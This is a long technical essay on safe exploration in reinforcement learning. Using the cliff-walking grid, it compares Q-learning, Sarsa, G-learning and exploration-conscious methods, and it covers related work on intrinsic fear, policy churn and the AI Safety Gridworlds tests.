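The Flappy Bird scores from Vu and Tran are noisy, and they are harder to trust because the paper's discussion and results table give different numbers. The discussion gives Q-learning an average of 225 for ε = 0 and 154 for ε = 0.1, fairly close to the table's figures, but it lists best games of 1,896 and 1,125, against 1,491 and 1,224 in the table. In both, Q-learning scores lower with exploration, and the differences may come from longer training runs behind the graphs. The Sarsa discrepancy is harder to dismiss because the text says exploration harms Sarsa too, though less than Q-learning,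 while in the table Sarsa does better with exploration, and its best game rises from 530 to 811.

Vu and Tran also compare Q-learning and Sarsa at ε = 0 and find that Q-learning reaches high scores sooner. They attribute this to Q-learning being off-policy, but without random actions there is hardly any difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. The result is more likely due to chance, since the standard deviation of the scores is about as large as their mean.

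The study's best evidence for the cliff effect is probably the difference in flight paths observed on screen. Measurements of the distance to the pipes at several values of ε would be better evidence than the scores.

### An off-policy rule that avoids the cliff

An off-policy rule can also keep away from the edge. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) describes one, called G-learning.

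G-learning starts from a *prior policy* ρ, usually one that picks every action with equal probability, and charges the agent for departing from it. The charge for an action is log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)), divided by a parameter β. While β is small, committing firmly to one action is expensive. Written for rewards, the target is:

target = r + (γ/β) × log Σ ρ(a′) × exp(β × G(s′, a′))

where G plays the part of Q. As β approaches zero, the second term becomes a plain average of the next state's values under the prior. As β grows without limit, it becomes the highest value, as in Q-learning. Applied to the same four values in the first edge cell, with a uniform prior, the formula gives:

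| β | Value backed up |
|---|---|
| near 0 | −37.5 |
| 0.1 | −15.2 |
| 1 | −12.1 |
| 10 | −11.1 |

For small β, G-learning backs up a much lower value than Expected Sarsa's −13.65, so it discourages the edge more strongly. Its formula does not include the exploration rate. Walking along the edge requires the agent to rule out "down" at every step, and G-learning penalizes this heavily early in training. Farther from the cliff, the agent can act almost randomly without much loss.

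Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a cliff grid with a penalty of 1 for each step and only 5 for a fall, using ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Over 250,000 steps, G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, and its values approached the optimal ones faster than those of Expected Sarsa or Q-learning. G-learning benefited from some tuning, since they chose how fast β should rise by trying several settings in five preliminary runs and keeping the one with the lowest penalty.

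This caution is temporary by design. As β rises, the target approaches Q-learning's, and the agent again comes to prefer the edge route. If ε is still 0.1 then, the agent will fall as a Q-learning agent does.

### Is Sarsa safe?

Writers often treat the cliff result as a general property of Sarsa. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) calls Sarsa "inherently more conservative", particularly where some actions have very bad consequences. Zhong (2024), in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, calls it "a conservative algorithm", though he acknowledges testing it only on a simple grid. A robotics paper, *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024), cites the cliff example to explain why Sarsa's policy can be safer.

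Sarsa maximises the expected return, just as Q-learning does, and differs only in allowing for the agent's own random actions. It has no separate preference for safety, so it will walk along the edge if those actions are rare enough. At ε = 0.001, the risk from all ten edge cells reduces the expected return by less than 0.3 points, whereas a detour reduces it by two, so a fully trained Sarsa agent takes the shortest route.

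If the −100 reward represents a fall that would destroy the machine, that route is a poor choice, because the agent would have about a 6% chance of surviving a thousand crossings, compared with about 78% one row higher. Sarsa learns its path using whatever penalty the designer has set for a fall.

Q-learning and Sarsa both take account of randomness in the environment, because both learn from the reward the agent received and the state it reached. Suppose that wind, rather than the agent's own exploration, pushed it off the edge on 2.5% of its steps there. Q-learning would then learn the detour too, because the falls would lower the value of moving along the edge even for an agent that always chose the best action.

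When an agent learns from recorded data, as in the robotics paper, the next action in Sarsa's update comes from the recording. The learned values therefore account for the mistakes of the person or program that generated the data, which may be more or less frequent than the robot's own.

There is also some direct evidence against treating Sarsa as the safe option. *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared Sarsa, Q-learning and a risk-averse version of Sarsa on cliff walking at low and high levels of uncertainty, using 50 random seeds. Ordinary Sarsa struggled to find the best path at both levels, and Q-learning came closer to the risk-averse version. That version, which steers exploration towards safer and more consistent actions, had higher and less variable returns than either standard rule. The comparison comes from the same paper that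 proposes the risk-averse version, but the improvement in returns still required adding risk aversion to Sarsa.

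## The best path for an agent that keeps exploring

A Sarsa agent that always explores at ε = 0.1 approaches the best behaviour available at that rate, but the convergence result doesn't identify which path that is. The *exploration-conscious optimal policy* is the set of greedy choices that gives the highest return when the agent keeps taking random actions at a fixed rate. The cliff grid is small enough that this policy can be calculated directly, without training an agent. These are the average returns of the three routes, including every slip, detour and repeated attempt.

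| Route | No exploration | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge of the cliff | −13 | about −52 |
| One row higher | −15 | about −20.7 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −21.6 |

The middle row is best at ε = 0.1, and the top row is less than a point behind.

### Moving the randomness into the environment

Shani and colleagues find this policy by solving an altered version of the grid. In the altered grid, the agent never explores, but with probability ε the environment replaces its chosen move with a random one. The agent then makes each move with the same probability as an epsilon-greedy agent in the original grid, and collects the same rewards. The ordinary optimal policy of the altered grid is therefore the exploration-conscious optimal policy of the original one.

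Write r(s, a) for the reward for action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) for the probability that the action leads to state s′. With k actions available, the altered rewards and transitions are:

r_ε(s, a) = (1 − ε) × r(s, a) + ε × (1/k) × Σ r(s, b)

P_ε(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) × P(s′|s, a) + ε × (1/k) × Σ P(s′|s, b)

Both sums run over all k actions b. Shani and colleagues allow any fixed policy in place of the uniform random draw. They write α for the exploration rate, which is ε here because α already stands for the step size.

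In the cell above the last piece of cliff, the rewards for the four moves average −25.75. At ε = 0.1, the altered reward for "right", "up" or "left" is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−25.75) = −3.475, and the altered reward for "down" is −92.575. One row higher, every move still gives −1. Each safe move from an edge cell therefore earns the agent about 2.5 points less than a move from the row above.

The random part is the same for every choice in a given cell, so it doesn't directly affect which move is best there. It affects the choice indirectly, by lowering the values of the cells the agent might enter next.

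Shani and colleagues say the altered problem is, as far as they know, a new approach, but Singh and colleagues used a similar construction in 2000 to prove their result about Sarsa with a fixed ε. In Singh and colleagues' version, the agent ranks all its actions and the environment draws one, with a fixed probability for each rank. Epsilon-greedy gives the top-ranked move a higher probability and the others equal probabilities, so with four moves, the 24 possible rankings reduce to the four choices in the later version.

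Learning algorithms for this objective are older still. Shani and colleagues credit them to John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994) and to work by Littman and others, which they date to 1997. Szepesvári and Littman wrote a report with the same title as the 1997 work, *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, in 1996. Singh and colleagues used that report's theory to show that exactly one set of action values fits a problem of this kind.

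### Two ways to record a random move

An epsilon-greedy agent chooses a move but sometimes makes a different one. Shani and colleagues describe two learning methods that differ in which of the two moves the agent updates.

The *expected* method updates the value of the move the agent made, using the Expected Sarsa target with ε held constant. The *surrogate* method updates the value of the move the agent chose and treats the random substitution as part of the environment. Suppose the agent chooses "right" on the edge, but a random draw replaces that move with "down" and the agent falls off the cliff. The expected method counts the fall against "down", and the surrogate method counts it against "right".

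The two methods learn different values but rank the moves in the same order. In the cell above the last piece of cliff, if the environment can replace only the next move, the surrogate values at ε = 0.1 are about −4.9 for "right", −6.7 for "up" and "left", and −104.8 for "down". The gaps between these values are all a tenth smaller than without exploration, and "right" is still best.

A weakness of the simplest surrogate method is that the agent never updates the value of a move it never chooses, even when random draws make it carry the move out. Shani and colleagues could not prove that this version converges. Their full algorithm keeps a second table of values and updates every action in the current state after each step. They proved that this algorithm converges under the usual conditions on step sizes, as does the expected method.

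### When a detour pays

A short calculation shows roughly how much exploration makes a detour worthwhile. Suppose the direct route has n exposed cells, and one of the k actions in each leads to a disaster that costs C points. At a risk of ε/k per exposed step, the route loses about nεC/k points. If a safe detour takes d extra steps at one point each, it pays when:

nεC/k > d, or equivalently ε > kd/(nC)

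On the cliff grid, the detour through the middle row avoids ten exposed cells and adds two steps. S is on both routes, so its risk cancels out. With four actions and a fall penalty of about 100 points, the routes are equally good when epsilon is 4 × 2/(10 × 100) = 0.8%, and the detour is better above that. At 0.8%, the ten edge cells cause a fall in about one crossing in fifty. That is an expected loss of about 2 points, the same as the penalty for the two extra steps.

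The threshold is inversely proportional to C, the penalty for a fall. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the detour would be the better path above 0.08%, and with 10,000 points, above 0.008%. A longer cliff also lowers the threshold, because the agent can avoid more danger for the same two extra steps.

Setting C to the penalty alone leaves out the progress the agent loses when it returns to S. If we include that progress, the agent loses between 102 and 111 points when it falls from the edge row, depending on the cell, and the threshold drops slightly to 0.75%. The correction is larger when the penalty is small. If a fall gave −10 instead of −100, the rough formula would give a threshold of 8%, but including lost progress would lower it to about 4.8%.

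When a fall ends the episode, C also includes the reward the agent can no longer collect. On the grid in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, an agent that falls also misses the 50 points for reaching the goal. If the cliff there is eight cells long, the agent loses about 145 points per fall on average, and the threshold is about 0.7%. An agent that kept exploring at either of the paper's nonzero rates, 10% or 20%, would have done better on the detour.

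A complete policy also needs an action for cells that the agent enters only by accident. If the agent slips down to the edge row, its current cell is equally dangerous whether it then goes up or right, so climbing back avoids only the dangerous cells still ahead. At ε = 0.03, each of those cells lowers the expected return by about 0.8 points, so the two-step detour is worthwhile if at least three remain. The agent should climb out of the first seven edge cells and continue along the edge from the last three.

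### One spare row or two

At ε = 0.1, an agent that follows the middle row and climbs back after each slip falls about once every 1,600 cells. Over ten cells, at 100 points per fall, it loses about 0.6 points to falls on average. The top row avoids nearly all of this loss but takes two more steps, so one spare row seems to be enough.

By the same estimate, moving from the middle row to the top is worthwhile when n(ε/k)²C > d, so the second threshold for ε is about k√(d/(nC)).

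| Cost of a fall | Leave the edge above | Move to the top row above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.008% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the penalty for a fall by ten divides the first threshold by ten but the second by only about three, because a fall from the middle row requires two slips.

This rough estimate leaves out lost progress and recovery steps. An agent that slips from the middle row to the edge normally has to climb back, which adds two steps even if it doesn't fall. An agent that slips from the top row can continue along the middle row. These effects favour the top row and lower the 18% threshold somewhat. They also reduce the gap between the routes at ε = 0.1 from about 1.4 points to the 0.9 in the first table, but the middle row stays ahead.

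Illustrations of the cliff experiment nevertheless usually show Sarsa on the top row. Noisy estimates are a likely reason, because a single unlucky Sarsa update can change an estimate by far more than the 0.9-point difference. The errors probably also push Sarsa toward the top row more often than away from it. If an unlucky fall makes the middle row look too dangerous, the agent moves up and rarely returns to correct its mistake, but if the middle row looks too safe, the agent keeps using it and soon corrects the error.

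Noise would also help explain why Sarsa scored roughly −25 per episode in Sutton and Barto's experiment, about four points below the best return possible at ε = 0.1. Taking the top row accounts for less than one of those points. Fluctuating estimates could cause most of the rest by making the agent occasionally choose poor moves.

Running Expected Sarsa, which has no sampling noise on this grid, would test this explanation. If noise causes the top-row path, Expected Sarsa at ε = 0.1 should settle in the middle row.

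### An upper limit on the loss

An exploring agent can fall short of the optimal return because it takes random actions and because its value estimates are wrong. Shani and colleagues prove a limit on the two losses together:

loss ≤ εL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − ε)γδ/(1 − γ)

The loss is the largest difference, over all states, between the best return without exploration and the return the exploring agent gets. The number δ is the largest error in the agent's state-value estimates for the altered problem. L is the largest value of L(s), the amount the agent loses by making one random move in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

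The first term accounts for the loss from random actions. This loss is at most εL per step on average, which adds up to at most εL/(1 − γ) with discounting. The second term accounts for the loss from estimation errors. It contains the factor 1 − ε because these errors do no harm on steps where the agent moves at random.

On the cliff grid, L is 28.75, the value of L(s) at the last edge cell. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 290 points. The middle-row agent loses fewer than eight points compared with the best return without exploration, so the limit is very loose here. This is because the formula applies the L(s) of the most dangerous cell to every step, although an agent on a good route rarely enters that cell. The first term cannot be made smaller in general, since Shani and colleagues give a single-state problem in which the loss from random actions equals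 it exactly.

By the formula, more exploration lowers the limit for a fixed δ only if 2γδ is greater than L. With the cliff, the agent's value estimates would have to be wrong by more than 14 points. Without the cliff, L would be little more than 1, so errors of less than a point would be enough. In practice, δ may change with ε. Shani and colleagues suggest that exploration-conscious values are easier to learn, but acknowledge they have not proved it.

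If the exploration rate varies by state, the first term depends on the largest value of ε(s) × L(s). The designer can then let the agent explore freely where random moves do little harm. On the cliff grid, L(s) never exceeds 1.25 outside the eleven dangerous states. Exploring at 1% in those states and 30% everywhere else would reduce the first term to about an eighth of its size at a uniform 10%. The designer has to know which states are dangerous to set these rates.

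### Lowering exploration after training

Shani and colleagues prove that a fully learned exploration-conscious policy never does worse when the designer lowers the exploration rate ε, even to zero. In every state, the learned greedy action is at least as good as the average random draw, given the values of the states that follow. Lowering ε replaces some random draws with the greedy action, so it cannot reduce the return. On the cliff grid, the middle-row policy's return rises from about −20.7 at ε = 0.1 to −15 with no exploration.

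The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that is still learning. If its greedy move in some cell is to walk into a wall, random moves are its only way out, and setting ε to zero would trap it there.

Reducing the exploration rate further does not always help. Shani and colleagues construct a problem where the agent learns at an exploration rate of 25%, and exploring means taking one particular alternative action. The learned policy takes a route worth 0.8. The alternative action leads to a route worth 1 minus the exploration rate, or 0.75 during training. Before discounting, the policy is worth 0.7875 at the training rate, 0.81 at 10% and 0.8 at zero. Both lower rates beat the training rate, as the proof shows they must, but the policy is worth more at 10% than at zero. At 10%, the alternative route is worth 0.9 and the agent still takes it occasionally, while at zero the agent never takes it.

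The guarantee also fails for Gaussian noise, a common way to explore when actions are continuous, as when an agent sets the force a motor applies. The agent adds a random number from a bell curve to the action it chose, so it almost never carries out exactly that action, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent carries out its chosen action on most steps.

Shani and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a problem with one state, where the reward has two equal peaks at actions −1 and +1 and a dip between them at 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action to aim for is 0, because the noise often moves the agent's action towards one of the peaks. The average reward is then about 0.23. If the designer removes the noise after training, the agent still aims for 0, as it learned to do, and gets about 0.21, while acting at either peak would give about 0.29.

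In practice, removing Gaussian noise usually seems to help. Shani and colleagues trained agents on six simulated control tasks, most of which involved walking or running robots, with a noise level of 0.2 and ten random seeds. The average score was higher without noise on all six tasks for a standard algorithm and for two exploration-conscious versions of it.

### The T-shaped cliff

Taking exploration into account can also lead an agent to give up on its goal. Shani and colleagues showed this in a maze they call *T-Cliff-Walking*. The agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the bottom right. Reaching the goal gives +1, while falling off the cliff gives −1 and ends the episode. A barrier divides the maze into two halves, connected only by a narrow passage. The three cells at the start of the cliff top give a tiny reward on every visit. With the discount factor of 0.99, an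 agent collecting this reward forever would gain only 0.01 in total.

At ε = 0.1, the algorithms performed badly because they needed more exploration to get through the passage, so Shani and colleagues raised ε to 0.3. At that rate, the best policy for an agent that keeps exploring is to stay on the left side. Crossing to the goal would expose it to so many random steps near the cliff that it would lose on average, and even a return of 0.01 is better than that.

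The guarantee about lower exploration is not much help here. If ε drops to zero after training, the agent does at least as well as before, but it stays on the left at least until it learns new values at the lower rate.

Shani and colleagues also varied the exploration rate across the maze. They set ε to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, and kept it at 0.3 elsewhere. Across 2,000 runs per algorithm, this improved the results of both exploration-conscious methods but did not help ordinary Q-learning. The policy Q-learning is designed to find does not depend on the exploration rates, so lowering them in the passage changed the target policy only for the other two methods.

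The two exploration-conscious methods also improved faster than Q-learning at the uniform rate, because they learned sooner which areas to avoid. Shani and colleagues argue that this caution helps an agent gather experience, since frequent falls keep it from seeing the rest of the maze. However, the agent gathers less experience of the places it avoids. That may not matter near a cliff, but it matters in this maze because those places include the goal.

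### Five Atari games

Shani and colleagues then tested both methods on five Atari games, using a neural network to estimate the action values. They chose games where one wrong move can end the episode, as on the cliff. The baseline was Double DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. All agents explored at ε = 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing. The table shows mean scores from their 2019 paper.

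| Game | Phase | Double DQN | Expected | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Training | 350 | 356 | 357 |
| Breakout | Test | 402 | 390 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | Training | −45 | −35 | −8 |
| Fishing Derby | Test | −37 | −19 | −3 |
| Frostbite | Training | 1,191 | 794 | 1,908 |
| Frostbite | Test | 1,720 | 1,638 | 2,686 |
| Qbert | Training | 13,221 | 13,431 | 14,240 |
| Qbert | Test | 15,627 | 15,780 | 16,082 |
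| Riverraid | Training | 8,602 | 8,811 | 11,476 |
| Riverraid | Test | 9,049 | 9,491 | 12,846 |

The surrogate method had the highest training score in every game and the highest test score in all but Breakout. Its clearest advantage was in Riverraid, where its test score was 42% above the baseline. The differences in Breakout and Qbert were small, and the 90% confidence intervals for the test scores overlapped in both games.

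These results are weaker evidence for exploration-conscious learning than they appear. The expected method aims for the same policy as the surrogate method, but it performed much like the baseline in most games and clearly worse in Frostbite during training. If the gains came from accounting for random actions, both methods should have shown them. The surrogate method's advantage more likely comes from storing the action the agent chose instead of the one it took, which changes how the network learns. The results also come from the simple version of the surrogate method, which has no convergence proof.

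The rise in scores from training to test doesn't confirm the guarantee about lower exploration either, because the baseline also improved in all five games. Random actions lower scores in these games whatever the agent has learned.

### Caution after exploration stops

Once the agent stops making random moves, a cautious path on the standard grid only wastes steps, two if it follows the middle row and four if it follows the top row.

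Those steps can still be worthwhile if something else might push the agent off course, such as a worn wheel or a faulty sensor. The threshold formula applies to these disturbances too. With ten edge cells and a loss of 100 points per fall, the middle row beats the edge if the chance of being pushed off is above 0.2% per cell, and the top row does if it is above roughly 0.4%. In Gymnasium's slippery version of the grid, the agent slides sideways far more often than that.

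Q-learning also accounts for disturbances present in training, so the agent doesn't need exploration to learn caution against them. Caution learned from exploration is most useful against disturbances that appear only after training. Random moves are a rough substitute for these, and work best when the disturbances resemble single, independent slips. The middle row leaves room for one bad step, but a gust of wind that carried the agent two cells towards the cliff would send it over the edge.

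Shani and colleagues note that caution can also hurt in games that demand precise play, as most Atari games do. Whether to keep the caution depends on how much reward the agent gives up. Two extra steps are worth taking to protect against an unexpected fault, but the agent in the T-shaped maze gives up nearly all the reward it could have earned. A designer who no longer needs the caution can lower ε gradually and keep training, so that the agent revisits the places it learned to avoid.

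## What changes with neural-network agents

A table for the cliff grid holds 148 action values, four for each of the 37 cells where the agent chooses a move. Each value stays the same until the agent tries that move in that cell again. A neural network computes all its estimates from one shared set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, so any update can change the values of states the agent did not visit. While learning about other states, the agent can therefore lose what it has learned about a dangerous one, and its greedy action there can change.

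### One network for every state

The network takes a description of the state as input and outputs one value for each action. In the basic neural version of Q-learning, the *deep Q-network* or DQN, the agent saves each transition (state, action, reward and next state) in a *replay buffer* and learns from random samples of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for one update, which draws a batch of transitions, looks up the network's value for the action taken in each, and adjusts the weights to bring those values closer to their targets. The code also limits the size of the adjustment to prevent rare unstable updates. A fall off a cliff produces an unusually large error, so this limit may especially slow learning about disasters.

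Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for the side effects. When the agent updates the value of action a in state s, the value of action b in another state x changes by about:

α × [target − Q(s, a)] × K

K, the dot product of the two values' gradients, measures how much the values depend on the same weights. In a table, K is 1 for the updated entry and 0 for every other entry.

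Suppose a fall lowers the value of "down" in one edge cell by 50 points. If K for "right" in a neighbouring cell is 5% of K for the updated value, "right" drops by 2.5 points there. For an agent that never explores, "right" is only two points better than "up" along the edge, so the greedy action in the neighbouring cell switches to "up" unless the update also lowers "up".

Neighbouring states tend to look alike, so K is often large between a state and the next one, which Q-learning uses to compute its target. Raising a value can then raise its own target, and the estimates can grow without limit. DQN reduces this risk by computing targets with an older copy of the network, the *target network*, which it refreshes every few thousand updates. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* found that DQN can still diverge in realistic tasks.

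### Forgetting disasters

An agent that gets better at avoiding a disaster also records fewer examples of it. Suppose an agent follows the middle row of the cliff grid, climbs back after each slip and keeps its latest 10,000 transitions in a buffer. At ε = 0.1, the buffer contains between three and four falls from the edge row on average. At ε = 0.01, the average is 0.04, so about 24 buffers out of 25 contain no falls. An agent that follows the edge row at ε = 0.01 would still have about 20 falls in its buffer.

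A table keeps its low value for "down" while the agent learns about other states, but a neural network may not, because training on new data can overwrite what it learned from old data (*catastrophic forgetting*). Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, argue that this traps DQN agents in a cycle where they learn to avoid a disaster, stop seeing examples of it, forget it, and eventually go back and have to learn again. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, since it no longer affects training once the last example has left the replay buffer. Keeping every transition only slows the cycle, because disasters become a shrinking share of the data.

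Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, *Adventure Seeker*, to show this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player 0.01 up or down the slope, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so higher is better, but going past either end kills the player and ends the episode. A good policy climbs to a safe height and turns back whenever the player gets too close to the top.

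The DQN agent quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into moving uphill from every position, which takes the player over the top after about 25 to 75 steps, depending on the start. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, which keeps rising up to the edge. Exploration is unlikely to be the main cause, because one random move shifts the player by only about a hundredth of the hill.

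A similar problem occurred in Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but DQN settled at a constant rate of failures.

This cycle continues only while the agent keeps learning, so a designer can stop it by freezing the weights after training. The designer needs to check the policy first, because the agent may have recently forgotten the danger.

### Intrinsic fear

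To break the cycle, Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear*, which gives the agent a second network, the *fear model*, to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to a disaster. After each disaster, the agent puts the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number of states it puts into the danger buffer each time is the *fear radius*. The fear model trains on equal numbers of examples from both buffers, so danger states remain half of its training data however rare disasters become.

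The agent then subtracts a penalty from the Q-learning target:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′) − λ × F(s′)

F(s′) is the fear model's estimate for the next state, and λ, the *fear factor*, sets the size of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes.

Cart-Pole needed a larger fear radius. With a short one, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20 to give the agent an earlier warning.

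They also tried the simpler fix of replaying disasters to the main network more often, but this did no better than ordinary DQN. They suspect that the agent needs to learn about the states leading up to a disaster as well as the disaster itself.

Lipton and colleagues got mixed results on three Atari games. They counted each lost life as a disaster and used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5.

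| Game | Reward compared with DQN | Disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Higher | About as many |
| Asteroids | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway | Rapid improvement, while DQN scored zero | Not the main comparison |

In Seaquest, the agent may have found a strategy that loses lives but earns enough extra reward to outweigh the fear penalty. The method makes disasters less attractive but does not forbid them, and the agent still explores with epsilon-greedy.

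Intrinsic fear also assumes that the best policy rarely enters danger states. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction p of the time, a perfect fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λp. With λ = 40, this guarantee is useful only if p is below 2.5%.

The cliff grid violates this assumption, because the shortest route passes through ten edge cells. If the fear model gave every edge cell a danger probability of 1 and the middle row a probability of 0, any λ above 0.2 would make the two-step detour better, even for an agent that never explored. The detour could be useful while the agent still takes random actions, but the agent would keep taking it after exploration stopped.

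### Greedy actions that keep changing

Even at ε = 0, a network's greedy action in a state can change often during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changed the greedy action in states from the replay buffer. They tested two agents on 15 Atari games, with three runs per game. The greedy action changed in about 9% of states per update in Double DQN, and in about 6% in R2D2, a larger agent with a memory of past observations.

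Schaul and colleagues call this *policy churn*. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer was about one. At this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action in an average state about a million times. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the greedy action in around 5% of states.

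They then tested whether churn could replace random exploration. Double DQN normally acts with its current network, which changes with every update. In some runs, they made it act with the target network instead. This removed most of the churn from its behaviour, because the target network stayed fixed for 120,000 game frames at a time.

| Network choosing the actions | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
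| Current network | Normal performance | Often about as good |
| Target network | Sometimes worse | Collapsed in most games |

All four versions explored heavily for the first 2% of training, as is usual. After that, churn alone often gave the agent enough variety. So if the network is still learning, a score at ε = 0 doesn't necessarily show how an agent performs without exploration.

Churn probably requires both a network whose updates can affect every state and a noisy learning process. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear function partway through training, churn dropped sharply. Keeping the data distribution fixed made little difference, and neither did replacing the Q-learning targets with the returns the agent had received. In a small game called *Catch*, exact calculation with a table took ten rounds to find the best policy, and the policy changes over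 all ten rounds added up to only 9% of states.

Near a cliff, churn should be less dangerous than random actions at the same rate. In the first edge cell, "right" is two points better than "up" but 102 points better than "down", so small errors will usually swap "right" and "up". Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn favours nearly optimal actions, which may help when some actions are deadly. Their experiment compared scores and did not test this directly.

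This advantage disappears if the network has forgotten the penalty for "down", because a small error can then make "down" the greedy action. Churn also produces deviations that last for several steps. If the network temporarily values "down" most highly in a whole column, the agent could move from the top row over the edge.

### Is churn worth keeping?

Later work has treated churn mainly as a problem to reduce. Tang and Berseth found that it occurs both in Q-learning and in methods that learn a policy directly, and that its effects can build up. One update changes values elsewhere, the agent uses those changed values in its next targets, and the errors feed into further updates. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises changes to the network's outputs on them. It reduced churn and improved learning in several kinds of task.

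*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that learn a series of tasks. These agents often lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, and churn rises as they lose it. Reducing churn improved performance across 24 environments and beat related methods in most of them. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* also links the loss of plasticity to churn, but changes the network's structure instead of the training rule.

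These results are compatible with churn helping exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that an agent acting with a copy of its network kept most of the benefit if it refreshed the copy at least every 1,000 updates or so. DQN therefore produces far more churn than it needs to explore, and a designer can probably remove much of it safely. Removing nearly all of it while setting ε to zero could leave the agent exploring too little, as in the collapsed Atari runs.

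### Danger and safety in similar states

Shared weights are useful when the same action is best in states that look alike. An agent that falls from one edge cell can learn to avoid stepping off the others without first falling from each one.

The same sharing can also lead an agent into danger. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained agents to cross a lava lake by a bridge and then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower. The grid looked almost the same, but the old route now led into the lava. After a million training steps, their two agents averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed grid. In some cases the agent ran straight into the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

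Excessive caution can spread too. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) that remembering a single frightening state can keep an agent away from everything near it. A self-driving car, for example, has to treat other vehicles as dangerous but still drive among them.

Sanchez and colleagues' alternative compares the agent's recent sequence of states with a few example sequences that lead to danger, and penalises close matches. The agent can learn from these examples without having accidents itself, whereas Lipton and colleagues' method requires it to have them. Sanchez and colleagues tested their method in *Sidewalk*, a simulated street where death ends the episode without a penalty. The method produced avoidance behaviour, but changing the threshold for a fear response also produced patterns they compare to anxiety disorders.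 The designer still has to decide how similar a situation must be before the agent avoids it.

### Whisky and gold

Three of Leike and colleagues' other grids test how an agent handles exploration. They trained two agents from that period, *Rainbow* and *A2C*. Rainbow is DQN with several improvements, and A2C is an on-policy method that learns action probabilities directly and does not use epsilon-greedy. Both used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each and trained for a million steps.

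In *whisky and gold*, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a gold coin and loses one point per step. A flask of whisky on the way is worth 5 points, but drinking it raises the exploration rate from a fixed 0.2 to 0.9. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so its network can learn separate values for the two conditions.

Rainbow drank the whisky and earned less reward with the Q-learning update, but learned to avoid the whisky with a Sarsa update. Leike and colleagues changed only the update rule between these two agents, so this comparison isolates the rule's effect better than one between Rainbow and A2C.

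Q-learning values the state after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking the whisky appears to gain 5 points. But at ε = 0.9 with four moves, the agent makes its greedy move only 32.5% of the time and moves in the opposite direction 22.5% of the time. In a straight corridor, it would advance by an average of one cell every ten steps. At that rate, it would lose much more than 5 points crossing even a few cells, and it might not reach the gold before the episode ended at 100 steps.

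On the cliff, the exploration rate is the same whatever the agent does, but here the agent can raise its own.

### Why multi-step returns change the result

Leike and colleagues had to turn off one of Rainbow's usual features to get this result. Rainbow normally uses *multi-step returns*, which add up several rewards before using an estimate. The three-step target is:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ × (the highest Q(s₃, a′) over all actions a′)

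The agent updates the value of the action that produced r₁. The next two rewards depend on the actions it took afterwards, including any random ones. Only the final term is calculated as if the agent acts greedily. The rule is therefore partly on-policy, even though it still takes a maximum as Q-learning does.

Leike and colleagues report that the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky with three-step returns. They used one-step returns in their experiments to keep the Q-learning agent fully off-policy.

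A straight corridor shows how the number of steps matters. After the drink, the first move in each target advances the agent one cell if it goes the right way, but each later move advances it a tenth of a cell on average. If we ignore discounting and the ends of the corridor, values learned from these targets imply the following journey times.

| Target | Expected steps per cell after the drink |
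|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 1 |
| Three-step return | 2.5 |
| Ten-step return | 5.3 |
| Sarsa | 10 |

The three-step estimate is still far too optimistic, but it can change the decision. If walking around the flask took no extra steps, the expected delay would outweigh the 5 points once the gold was about four cells away.

Three-step returns would also move a Q-learning agent away from the cliff. About two thirds of the random actions along the edge would affect its targets, so the detour through the middle row would have a higher estimated value when ε is above about 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for Sarsa.

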